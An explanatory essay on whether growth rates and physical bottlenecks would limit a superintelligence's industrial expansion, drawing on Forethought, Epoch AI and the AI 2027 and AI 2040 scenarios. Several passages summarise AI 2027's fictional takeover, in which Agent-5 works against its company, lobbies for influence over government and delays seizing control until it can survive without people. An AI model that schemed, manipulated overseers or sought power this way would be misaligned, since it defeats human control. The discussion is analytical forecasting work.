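# Would growth curves and physical bottlenecks limit a superintelligence?

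## What fast-takeoff scenarios claim about industry

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The term covers both a system slightly better than the best engineers and one that no engineer could follow. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in months or a few years. Fast-takeoff scenarios usually extend to the physical economy, with AI systems taking over factory design and management while robots take over the work inside. The factories then produce more robots and more factories, until total output doubles every year or faster. At about 3% annual growth, the world economy takes more than two decades to double.

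*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the outlook behind these scenarios into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Someone may believe that superintelligence is close but reject the third claim, expecting steel mills and shipping lanes to change slowly.

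### Two feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better successor, which could do the same, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, or directing robots that build more chip factories. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting improved chips out of existing factories takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

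A loop of this kind accelerates only if doubling the research effort going into AI software makes the software more than twice as efficient. The next doubling then has more than twice the effort behind it and arrives sooner. If the software becomes less than twice as efficient, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth slows. Forethought uses an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

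The arithmetic is more favourable for physical production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials hold out, and if the robots also improve, they can build more than twice as many. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is named after this second loop, in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots, so physical output compounds.

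Machines have helped make machines for two centuries without causing an industrial explosion. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), this is because machines needed people to work with them, so a growing stock of machines eventually ran short of workers. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, that constraint would disappear. The limit on growth would then be how fast physical capital can reproduce itself, which is the starting point of *The AI industrial explosion*, a series on growth after automation. Physical capital would reproduce itself if a set of mines, mills and factories could together make every part in the set, even if no single robot could copy itself.

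Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because physical work is harder to automate. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, all done on computers, and it produces documents, code and meeting notes that a model can learn from. Nobody has a comparable record of how people fit pipes or repair a conveyor, and collecting one is expensive.

Forethought also gives two reasons why the industrial loop would run more slowly at first. The first is the pace of the underlying technology. The computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while Forethought guesses that the doubling time for robots is one to four years. That guess is rough, and at its fast end robots would improve faster than chips. The second reason, the time needed for manufacturing and construction,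 is stronger. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that has perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to manufacture millions of them. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training a model.

Neither reason sets the speed permanently. Better technology could shorten the delays, and the two loops reinforce each other, since more factories mean more chips and more power for AI.

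### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought describes an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, people still do the manual work and AI directs it. Workers might wear a phone with a camera and a microphone so that an AI system can watch each task and give advice as they work. The same data would let AI reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage could begin early because it needs no new hardware. It ends because there is a limit to how efficiently human bodies can work.

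Robots would then gradually replace the workers, with people keeping the jobs at which they have the greatest advantage until robots are better at those too. Many early robots might be human-shaped, because existing equipment suits human hands and height. Later robots could have other shapes, and the machinery around them could change to match. Once robots can do every job in the economy, including making robots, robot production no longer needs human labor.

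The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought argues that small things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in more material per unit of mass. Designers who want faster growth would therefore keep making the machines smaller.

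Forethought calls this picture schematic and allows that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before robot factories expand greatly. Much of the dispute over speed is about whether a superintelligence could skip that middle stage.

### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows at a constant rate doubles at regular intervals. If *g* is the continuous growth rate per year, the doubling time is 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 3% a year, the economy doubles about every 23 years. Economists normally quote growth as the percentage by which one year's output exceeds the previous year's, and the table does the same. The two measures nearly agree at small rates but differ at large ones. An economy that doubles in a year has grown by 100% by the usual measure, but its continuous rate is 69.3%.

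| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Predictions of growth from AI span most of this table. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several from people close to the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Over a decade, an economy growing 5% a year would become 1.6 times as large, while one doubling every year would become about a thousand times as large.

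Doubling times also provide a test for takeoff speed without requiring a definition of superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first completes one within a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reproduces this definition. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

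Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure technology directly. The baseline is the average pace at which batteries, materials, robotics and similar fields have improved over the past 20 years or so. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in them. Cotra's measure of invention could diverge from Christiano's measure of production for some time, because a laboratory can have a working design years before factories mass-produce it.

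The industrial explosion is a claim about physical output, such as buildings, machines, power stations and goods. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the market value of what an economy produces, and an industry that becomes extremely productive can shrink as a share of it. In the United States, farm productivity rose enormously, but people did not want to eat that much more, and agriculture now makes up less than one percent of GDP. GDP could therefore grow less than the number of robots and factories does.

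### Floors, ceilings and forecasts

An estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow may be a floor, a ceiling or a forecast. A floor is a speed the economy could reach even under deliberately conservative assumptions about technology. A ceiling is a speed or size it cannot exceed because of physical law or a scarce resource. A forecast is a judgement about what will happen, so it has to account for politics, money, wars and what people want.

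The same figure can be mistaken for a floor, a ceiling or a forecast. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in ten months. This is good evidence for a floor on how fast factories can be built, because human crews did it with ordinary equipment and a better-organised workforce could presumably do it again. It is no evidence for a ceiling, since it doesn't show that five months is impossible. Nor does it support a forecast that factories will generally go up in ten months, because most projects lack the land, permits and urgency that this one had.

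*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If that estimate assumes today's machines, it is a lower bound on the growth that technology would permit, and a superintelligence might be able to exceed it. Actual growth could still be slower, because governments might forbid full automation or owners might spend their profits instead of building more factories and machines.

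*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one of its calculations as "more like a soft lower bound". The calculation assumes that only the earnings of existing robots fund new ones. "Soft" is a fair description because the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Outside investment would speed up growth in the number of robots, but spending some of the earnings on other things would slow it down.

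### AI and expectations at the end of 2026

AI already does much of the cognitive work that the scenarios call for. It has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, as Binder notes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can overestimate AI's abilities because real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that extrapolations from such benchmarks overstate the length of task that AI handles reliably inside those companies by factors of 33 and 41.

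There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, the evaluation group to which Kinniment and colleagues belong, found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check the whole argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

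That assessment moved many forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *The Singularity has been postponed*, by the economist Quiggin (2026), compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away, though the post relies on a book review that Quiggin wrote in 2005. These forecasts concern cognitive ability and don't cover how long robots and factories would take to follow.

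### Two opposed objections

Some critics think the scenarios have industry growing too slowly. AI 2027 and AI 2040, the best-known scenarios, describe a world transformed by robots and factories that a present-day engineer would recognise, which these critics consider a failure of imagination. They argue that a mind far more capable than the best human engineers would not keep using human-sized robots and converted car plants if physics allows machines that reproduce much faster, and that living things show it does. In their view, a growth rate calculated from existing factories is a lower bound that readers have mistaken for a forecast.

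Others think the scenarios are much too fast, even if superintelligence is possible. The engineer and blogger geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, draws on experience of making a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after twenty minutes, a chip takes three months to make, and a cargo boat from China takes three weeks, which faster thinking would not shorten. The economists Jones and Tonetti make the related argument that when tasks in an economy substitute poorly for one another, those still done by slowly improving human labour hold back total output, even if machines have taken over most of the rest.

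Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but they consider GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their figure applies to advanced economies where people still do some of the work, while Binder's yearly doubling describes what machines could do once they had taken over all of it. Both could be correct, in which case the disagreement is about how long the transition would take.

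## The objection that these scenarios make superintelligence too weak

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) closely matches Binder's yearly doubling. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. That October, a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against the company, and the story splits into two endings. In the ending its authors thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps using the AI and has superintelligence by December, and the AI eventually takes over.

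By the middle of 2028, the AI in that ending, Agent-5, is far beyond the best human minds in every field. Its copies think about 200 times as fast as a person, so in six months they accumulate roughly a century of collective history. The industry Agent-5 builds is much less strange than Agent-5 itself, and some critics think this is the scenario's main mistake.

### From car plants to a robot economy

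In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for the pay. Agent-5 talks them through every detail of factory construction over smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and weapons, but most of it makes more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

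In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland model the robot build-up on the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligences could run such a conversion about five times faster. Existing factories would make robots, the robots would help build better factories, and those factories would make better robots. This would continue until the robot economy was as large as the human one and needed its own mines and power stations.

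The scenario doesn't specify the robots' size. It mentions "a variety of robots", and the weapons include swarms of insect-sized drones. But an industry that starts from car plants and employs human builders presumably consists of machines about the size of people and vehicles.

A million robots a month is also less extreme than it sounds. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, humanoid production alone would reach a million a month in the first half of 2030, about a year and a half after Agent-5 gets there. Epoch's estimate assumes human managers and engineers throughout, and no superintelligence.

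The authors say the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own. Trade shortens the doubling time at first, because a small robot economy can buy or scavenge machines and materials from a much larger human one. The benefit fades once the zones need more than the human economy can supply.

The one-year figure rests partly on a rough estimate of how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet of floor. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 590,000 tons, but it probably weighs less, because a tall building needs stronger supports than a low one. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. It therefore produces its own weight in cars in less than five months, well within the scenario's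 "less than a year".

But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A car plant buys steel, glass, batteries and chips from other companies, so the comparison leaves out much of the equipment behind those 1.5 million tons, which is in mines, smelters and chip factories. A car plant also can't make the presses and paint shops that another car plant needs. The calculation is good evidence that modern factories can process a lot of material quickly, but it is a weak estimate of how fast an economy could copy itself. Binder's figure, which draws on data for industry as a whole, is better support for a doubling time of about a year.

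### The faster options in the box

A collapsible box beside this part of the story gives a much wider range of speeds. It starts with the car factory, then describes that comparison as a possible "dramatic underestimate", because plants and insects often double in weeks. Perhaps robots could eventually become as intricate as living things, and their economy could double as quickly.

They then suggest that even this could be too slow. An insect has to carry everything it needs to reproduce inside one body, while an economy can divide the work among specialised machines. Bacteria reproduce in hours, so the robot economy might look like a new kind of indigestible algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Other engineered species would eat the algae and turn it into useful materials for floating factories, which would build rockets and more floating factories.

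The two-month estimate is arithmetically possible. A single cell a hundredth of a millimetre across would need about 82 doublings to cover the oceans, which would take 41 days at two doublings a day if light and nutrients never ran short. They would run short, and the estimates are conditional on raw materials being available.

| Reference point in *AI 2027* | Doubling time | Growth compared with today's economy |
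|---|---|---|
| Human economy today | about 20 years | 1 |
| Fastest-developing countries | under 10 years | more than 2 times as fast |
| Special economic zones without trade | about 1 year | 20 times |
| Growth that the story depicts | 7 to 8 months | about 30 times |
| Plants and insects | weeks | hundreds of times |
| Ocean algae | half a day | about 15,000 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure these differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In their story, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. The algae economy would grow about four orders of magnitude faster than today's, which is several hundred times faster than the economy in the story. They don't claim to know where in this range the truth lies. They compare the question to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars, and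 when the first such factory would exist.

Another well-known image from the project is about AI research, though it is sometimes taken to be about industry. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) try to estimate how far AI could surpass people at AI research. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were average for the company. The median answer was about six times, or about three times counting only "research taste", the judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them.

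From this they guess that the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their colleagues, and that non-human minds could go further still. They compare their uncertainty about how much further to that of "a caveman walking down the beach and into the ocean", who finds the water getting too deep to walk in and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

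Another remark in the supplement matters more for industry. AI research in the scenario eventually runs a million times faster than unaided people could do it, and the authors write that the story "would go basically the same" if the speed-up stopped at a thousand. They mean this as reassurance that their uncertainty about the number doesn't matter much. But it also means that much of the intelligence they assume has no effect on the factories.

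### Yearly doubling under a slowdown

The one-year figure looks stranger beside the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to hold AI back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote much of *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan could serve as a "floor", or minimum standard, for judging politicians' proposals. This floor has nothing to do with how fast an economy can grow.

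Even with the slowdown, the economy in *AI 2040* roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AI Futures Project has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, and says it would grow more without governments' severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Doubling every year would mean growing about 1,000-fold in ten years, so "every year" is a loose description of 200-fold growth, which is a doubling about every 16 months.

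So an economy without superintelligence, and with treaty limits on its robots, doubles nearly as fast as one in which a superintelligence plans everything and the usual rules don't apply. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since one is for output in zones that start small and the other is for world GDP. The *AI 2040* economy also has several more years of robotics behind it. Even so, it is hard to see why removing the limits and adding a superintelligence should make so little difference, so either growth is too fast in the scenario with limits or too slow in the one with superintelligence.

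### The case for smaller machines

The critics who find *AI 2027* too tame believe the unrestrained economy grows too slowly. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. What reproduces in the main story is a set of factories, together with the mines and robots that serve them.
2. There are very strong incentives to make the self-replicating unit as small as possible. A smaller one copies itself faster, and one that lives off its surroundings doesn't depend on anybody's supply chain.
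3. Millions of superintelligences, each thinking tens or hundreds of times faster than a person, would make headway in synthetic biology or nanotechnology within a few years.
4. They would therefore build smaller self-replicators, and the robot economy in the story is a lower bound on how fast industry would grow.

The description of the story is accurate, although the box shows that the authors had thought of the alternative.

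Compounding makes the claim about incentives stronger than it may look. Suppose one country has a robot economy that doubles every year, and a rival has a self-replicator that doubles every month but begins with a millionth of the capacity. The rival is about 20 doublings behind and gains 11 a year, so it catches up in less than two years. If it began with a billionth of the capacity, it would catch up in less than three. At growth rates like these, a small head start in the faster-growing technology outweighs even a very large lead in factories.

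But fast copying isn't enough by itself. Bacteria already reproduce far faster than factories, but they can't build turbines. The critics allow for this by specifying the smallest replicator that is useful enough, which makes their argument more reasonable but less definite. The more a machine has to make, the more parts it needs, so the advantage of being small may shrink. How much it shrinks is an engineering question that can't be answered with a general argument about incentives.

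Incentives also depend on who is in charge, and in the scenario Agent-5 values reliability much more than speed. It would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually own by reaching the stars a few years later, but it might lose everything if it attempted a takeover and failed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Filan asks why the AI waits until 2030 when it has effectively won by the end of 2027. Lifland replies that it wants to be extremely confident that it can survive without people, which requires an industrial base. He adds that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

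If that base could grow from a vat of engineered cells, the two-year wait might shrink to months. An AI that already feels safe would have little reason to take risks to shorten the wait, but two countries in an arms race would have plenty. The story has such a race in 2028, before the two sides make a deal in 2029. The pressure to find something faster than a factory would be greatest during the race, while the zones are filling up with factories.

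The critics' most important claim is that superintelligences would make headway in biology or nanotechnology. They put the burden of proof on anyone who leaves these technologies out, since doing so amounts to predicting that millions of minds better and faster than the best human scientists would make no progress on them for years. That makes the omission look hard to justify. But a century of thinking in six months helps only to the extent that a lack of thinking was holding back progress. If the work depends on slow experiments, Agent-5 has had the same six months for experiments as everyone else. The critics answer that robots able to run factories could also run laboratories, at enormous scale and in parallel.

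They also argue that even if biology and nanotechnology are off limits, a forecaster should choose the smallest self-replicator that a sceptic will accept, rather than going straight to a car plant. A sceptic might dismiss molecular machines but accept a cluster of automated workshops that each fit in a shipping container. If such a cluster could copy itself faster than an industrial region could, the scenario would still be too slow, and the objection would no longer depend on disputed science.

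The conclusion is a little too strong. An estimate is a floor if every assumption behind it is deliberately conservative, and *AI 2027* is conservative only about the design of the machines. It is rather generous about everything else. It assumes that governments waive the rules, investors supply trillions, and the wartime conversion goes five times faster than it did in the 1940s. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect that materials won't run out, because by then superintelligences will have found new deposits and invented undersea mining robots and new ways of processing ore. If any of this failed, growth could be slower than in the story, even with a superintelligence in charge. Binder's estimate is a better candidate for a floor, although it also assumes full automation.

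### How the authors respond

The team behind the scenario accepts much of the criticism. Asked on AXRP how realistic the scenario is, Lifland describes a problem with writing any forecast as a story. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of an extremely strange event. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over the story's five years is about 84%. The resulting story is therefore unusually quiet. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks they probably didn't go far enough.

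The authors make a similar admission about politics in the scenario itself, saying that it probably underestimates the power of superhuman persuasion. Agent-5 gains influence over the American government by ordinary lobbying, and they note that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical lobbyist.

There are also three defences, which don't fit together very well. One is that the document does include the faster possibilities, in a box that readers can open. This shows that they weren't overlooked, but they don't affect the plot. The zones fill up, the factories spread over the prairies and icecaps, and everything happens at the pace of the slower economy. The zones also seem to be more than a storytelling device. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo was asked about life in 2030 if AI stays under control. He could imagine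 most people living much as they do now, near special economic zones full of robot factories, though he said he wasn't sure.

*AI 2027* says it basically agrees with Forethought's short treatment of the subject. Forethought does include nanotechnology in its main sequence, and thinks physical labour might then double in days or weeks. So not everyone in the field agreed on leaving nanotechnology out.

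Another defence is that a respectable assumption persuades more people. Lifland says that each very strange event would have given critics more to attack, since any particular one is unlikely to happen. The box on persuasion does not claim that an AI could talk anyone into anything, partly because such claims make readers sceptical. This approach seems to have helped the scenario reach an audience. Millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance. A reader who thinks nanotechnology is impossible might have stopped at the first mention of it.

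But this is a reason to write the scenario a certain way, and it has no bearing on what would happen. The authors state that their goal is predictive accuracy. If they kept the industry familiar to be believed, the one-year doubling time is partly a concession to readers, and nobody should cite it as their best guess about a superintelligence. Policymakers who plan around special economic zones could be badly surprised by a superintelligence that doesn't need them.

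The last defence is that nobody can describe what a much smarter mind would do. AI 2027 compares forecasting events from late 2027 onwards to predicting the chess moves of a far better player. Its authors could have written only that Agent-5 finds some way to win, but they think the project would then have lost most of its value, so they chose moves they could understand. This is a fair explanation of the story, but it also supports the critics, because moves that a weaker player can foresee are unlikely to be the best ones available.

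In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both seriously would expect a long, gradual transition. A self-replicator that doesn't need factories would remove the delay of building them, one of the main examples of the second kind, so whether one is feasible affects the expected pace of the transition as well as the scenario's ending.

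### What a billion experts could build

A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can be fairly sure that the grandmaster will do at least as well as a strong club player would in the same position. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) applies this reasoning to technology. Suppose a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years. Then a billion much smarter AIs could as well, even if nobody can say how.

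Let *T*(*a*) be the shortest time in which a group of AIs with ability *a* could develop some technology, given a certain number of copies and certain equipment and permissions. Suppose a second group, with ability *b*, has the same resources and can do everything the first group can, at least as well and as quickly. Then *T*(*b*) ≤ *T*(*a*), because the second group could carry out the first group's plan.

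The smarter AIs must be at least as good at *every* task in the plan, not just better on average. Abilities may well be uneven, as Epoch points out. An AI could surpass every mathematician but be worse than a good technician at noticing a contaminated sample. The resources must also match. If a smarter model needs ten times the computing power, the same data centres can run only a tenth as many copies, so the comparison is no longer between a billion and a billion.

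What expert-level AIs could do is also only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If a careful study found that a billion expert-level AIs probably couldn't build a certain machine within five years, smarter ones still might. Epoch thinks a negative result would be useful even so, because the two sides would then know which extra abilities they were arguing about.

This reasoning is about what could happen. Whether it happens depends on someone wanting to do it and being free to do it. American astronauts last walked on the moon in 1972, and nobody returned in the next fifty years, although the technology existed and the world was growing richer. That gap is not evidence that engineers had become less capable.

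The same applies to the growth of an automated economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which automated factories could double their number every two years if they made nothing but factories. If only three quarters of them make factories and the rest make other goods, the stock grows 1.75-fold in two years and doubles about every two and a half. If we extend the example so that only one quarter make factories, the doubling time would be about six years. The technology is the same in all three cases, and only the owners' preferences differ.

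Growth in *AI 2040* is also limited by choice. Governments restrict robot production and AI progress, so the economy grows more slowly than its technology would allow. A superintelligence might make such restraint easier, for example by helping governments detect treaty violations. It might also have its own reasons to wait, as Agent-5 does.

Critics can reply that restraint has to hold everywhere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that only a few countries need to abandon restraint for it to fail, and that with a fast enough self-replicator, a country starting from almost nothing could overtake the rest in a couple of years. This is a serious objection to relying on restraint, but it concerns politics and enforcement, and the lower-bound argument doesn't settle it.

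### Working out how hard a technology is

Ajeya Cotra makes the boldest version of the claim that *AI 2027* is too tame. Cotra measures takeoff speed in years of technological progress, and expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after they start to invent technologies far faster than people can. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly lead to AIs far better than any human expert. But the further claim that enough such AIs could build these technologies in a couple of years assumes that a shortage of excellent workers has held the technologies back, and Epoch says that almost nobody has checked this assumption.

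It is possible to check, at least roughly, and Epoch proposes how:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and send them on at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs are like: how many there are, how fast they run, and what robots or other equipment they control. One could assume, for instance, that each can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.
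3. Estimate how long these AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Researchers could then vary the assumptions and see which ones the answer depends on. If making the AIs a hundred times faster hardly changes the date, thinking isn't the bottleneck for that technology. If it brings the date forward by decades, the critics of *AI 2027* have a much stronger case.

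Such a study would also improve on the comparisons in the *AI 2027* box. Epoch accepts that physical things can multiply very quickly, since fruit fly populations can double in days. But it considers this weak evidence about what AI would build, because anyone who prefers a slower answer can pick a slower comparison. GDP has a different weakness, because we can't tell from a forecast of a hundredfold rise whether anyone could build a particular machine.

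The method has a history under the name of exploratory engineering, which means working out in detail whether a machine could function before anyone is able to build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation states that a rocket's gain in speed equals the speed of its exhaust multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass:

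Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

A rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. A modern engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out roughly 13 times as heavy as it ends up, which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder exhaust moves at around one kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to start out more than 70,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore work out that liquid fuels were feasible and gunpowder was not, without knowing how to build a pump or a combustion chamber.

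Epoch's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who suggested communications satellites about 19 years ahead of his time. Three of them, in fixed positions high above the equator, could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

Epoch admits that it chose these examples to support its point, and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were visible. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke also each asked whether one device could perform one function, which a few well-understood laws of physics could answer. A general-purpose self-replicator has to gather materials, refine them, make all its own parts and assemble them, and any of these steps could fail for reasons nobody has thought of yet. Both examples also showed that something was possible without showing when it would exist, whereas Cotra's claim gives a date.

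Some studies come close to what Epoch has in mind. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-replicating probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe, but they made no explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch can think of only one public study that does, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. An economy with plenty of robot labour could build this system, and it could double within weeks. The design covers only power generation, so the critics of *AI 2027* need a similar calculation for a machine that can make everything else.

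## Whether growth and learning curves from human industry would still hold

We can also use two kinds of past trend to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, without first designing a self-replicator. A growth curve plots total output against time, and an experience curve plots the cost of making something against the number made so far. People who expect AI to change little often point to the remarkably steady growth curve of rich countries, while Forethought uses experience curves to argue that a robot economy would keep speeding up. Both kinds of curve come from economies where people did the work, so either might not hold once machines do it.

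### Steady growth and the acceleration before it

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and the Great Depression is the only large interruption. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year. But the survey gave them figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI or earlier periods.

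Over the longer record, however, growth in world output has sped up. It first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At 0.03% a year, output takes about 2,300 years to double. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

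In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) traces the acceleration to a loop in which better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop was powerful because ideas don't run out when more people use them. Twice as many farmers with twice as much land and equipment can grow twice as much grain by the same methods. If the larger population also improves the methods, output more than doubles.

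The loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra output then made people wealthier and better educated rather than more numerous. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts.

The evidence for the loop is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions isolated from one another since about 10,000 BC. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population at the start. The chance of a coincidental match is 1 in 120, but Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate. David Roodman fitted a model of the loop to the historical data and found that growth around the industrial revolution was faster than the model could easily explain. That favours the view that growth took a single large step at that time instead of accelerating smoothly for millennia,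 but the ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the matter.

A rival explanation for why the acceleration stopped is that new ideas became harder to find. Davidson thinks this probably wasn't the main cause. In several growth models, growth would have continued to accelerate through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate economists observe.

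### Workers that factories can build

If robots could do every job, more output would again mean more workers, some of whom would do research. Davidson argues that this would restore the old feedback loop, with robots in place of children.

This is a good reason not to apply the 2% trend to an automated economy. The trend comes from a period in which no amount of investment could quickly produce another engineer. Restoring the loop would tend to make growth accelerate, but we can infer little from this about how fast growth would get. Between 1979 and 2018 China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year, partly by adopting technology that other countries already had, and no large economy has sustained much more than that. Davidson replies that growth rates of 0.3% and 3% were also unprecedented when they first happened.

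In 2021 Davidson estimated a more than one-in-three chance that robots able to do any human job would push world growth above 30% a year. Davidson's doubts were mostly about bottlenecks, such as regulation, materials and experiments. Davidson saw a less than 50% chance that one of these would keep growth below 30%, but admitted to having spent very little time on the question.

### Experience curves

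In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *x* is the number of units made so far and *C*₁ is the cost of the first, the cost of the next one is

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁*x*^(−*b*)

where *b* measures how steep the curve is. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the cost halves after 1/*b* doublings. If *b* is one third, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%, and three doublings halve it.

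Forethought could find no trustworthy curve for robots, so it collected figures for other industries. The last column of the table shows these figures as the fall in cost per doubling.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% |
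| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 21% |
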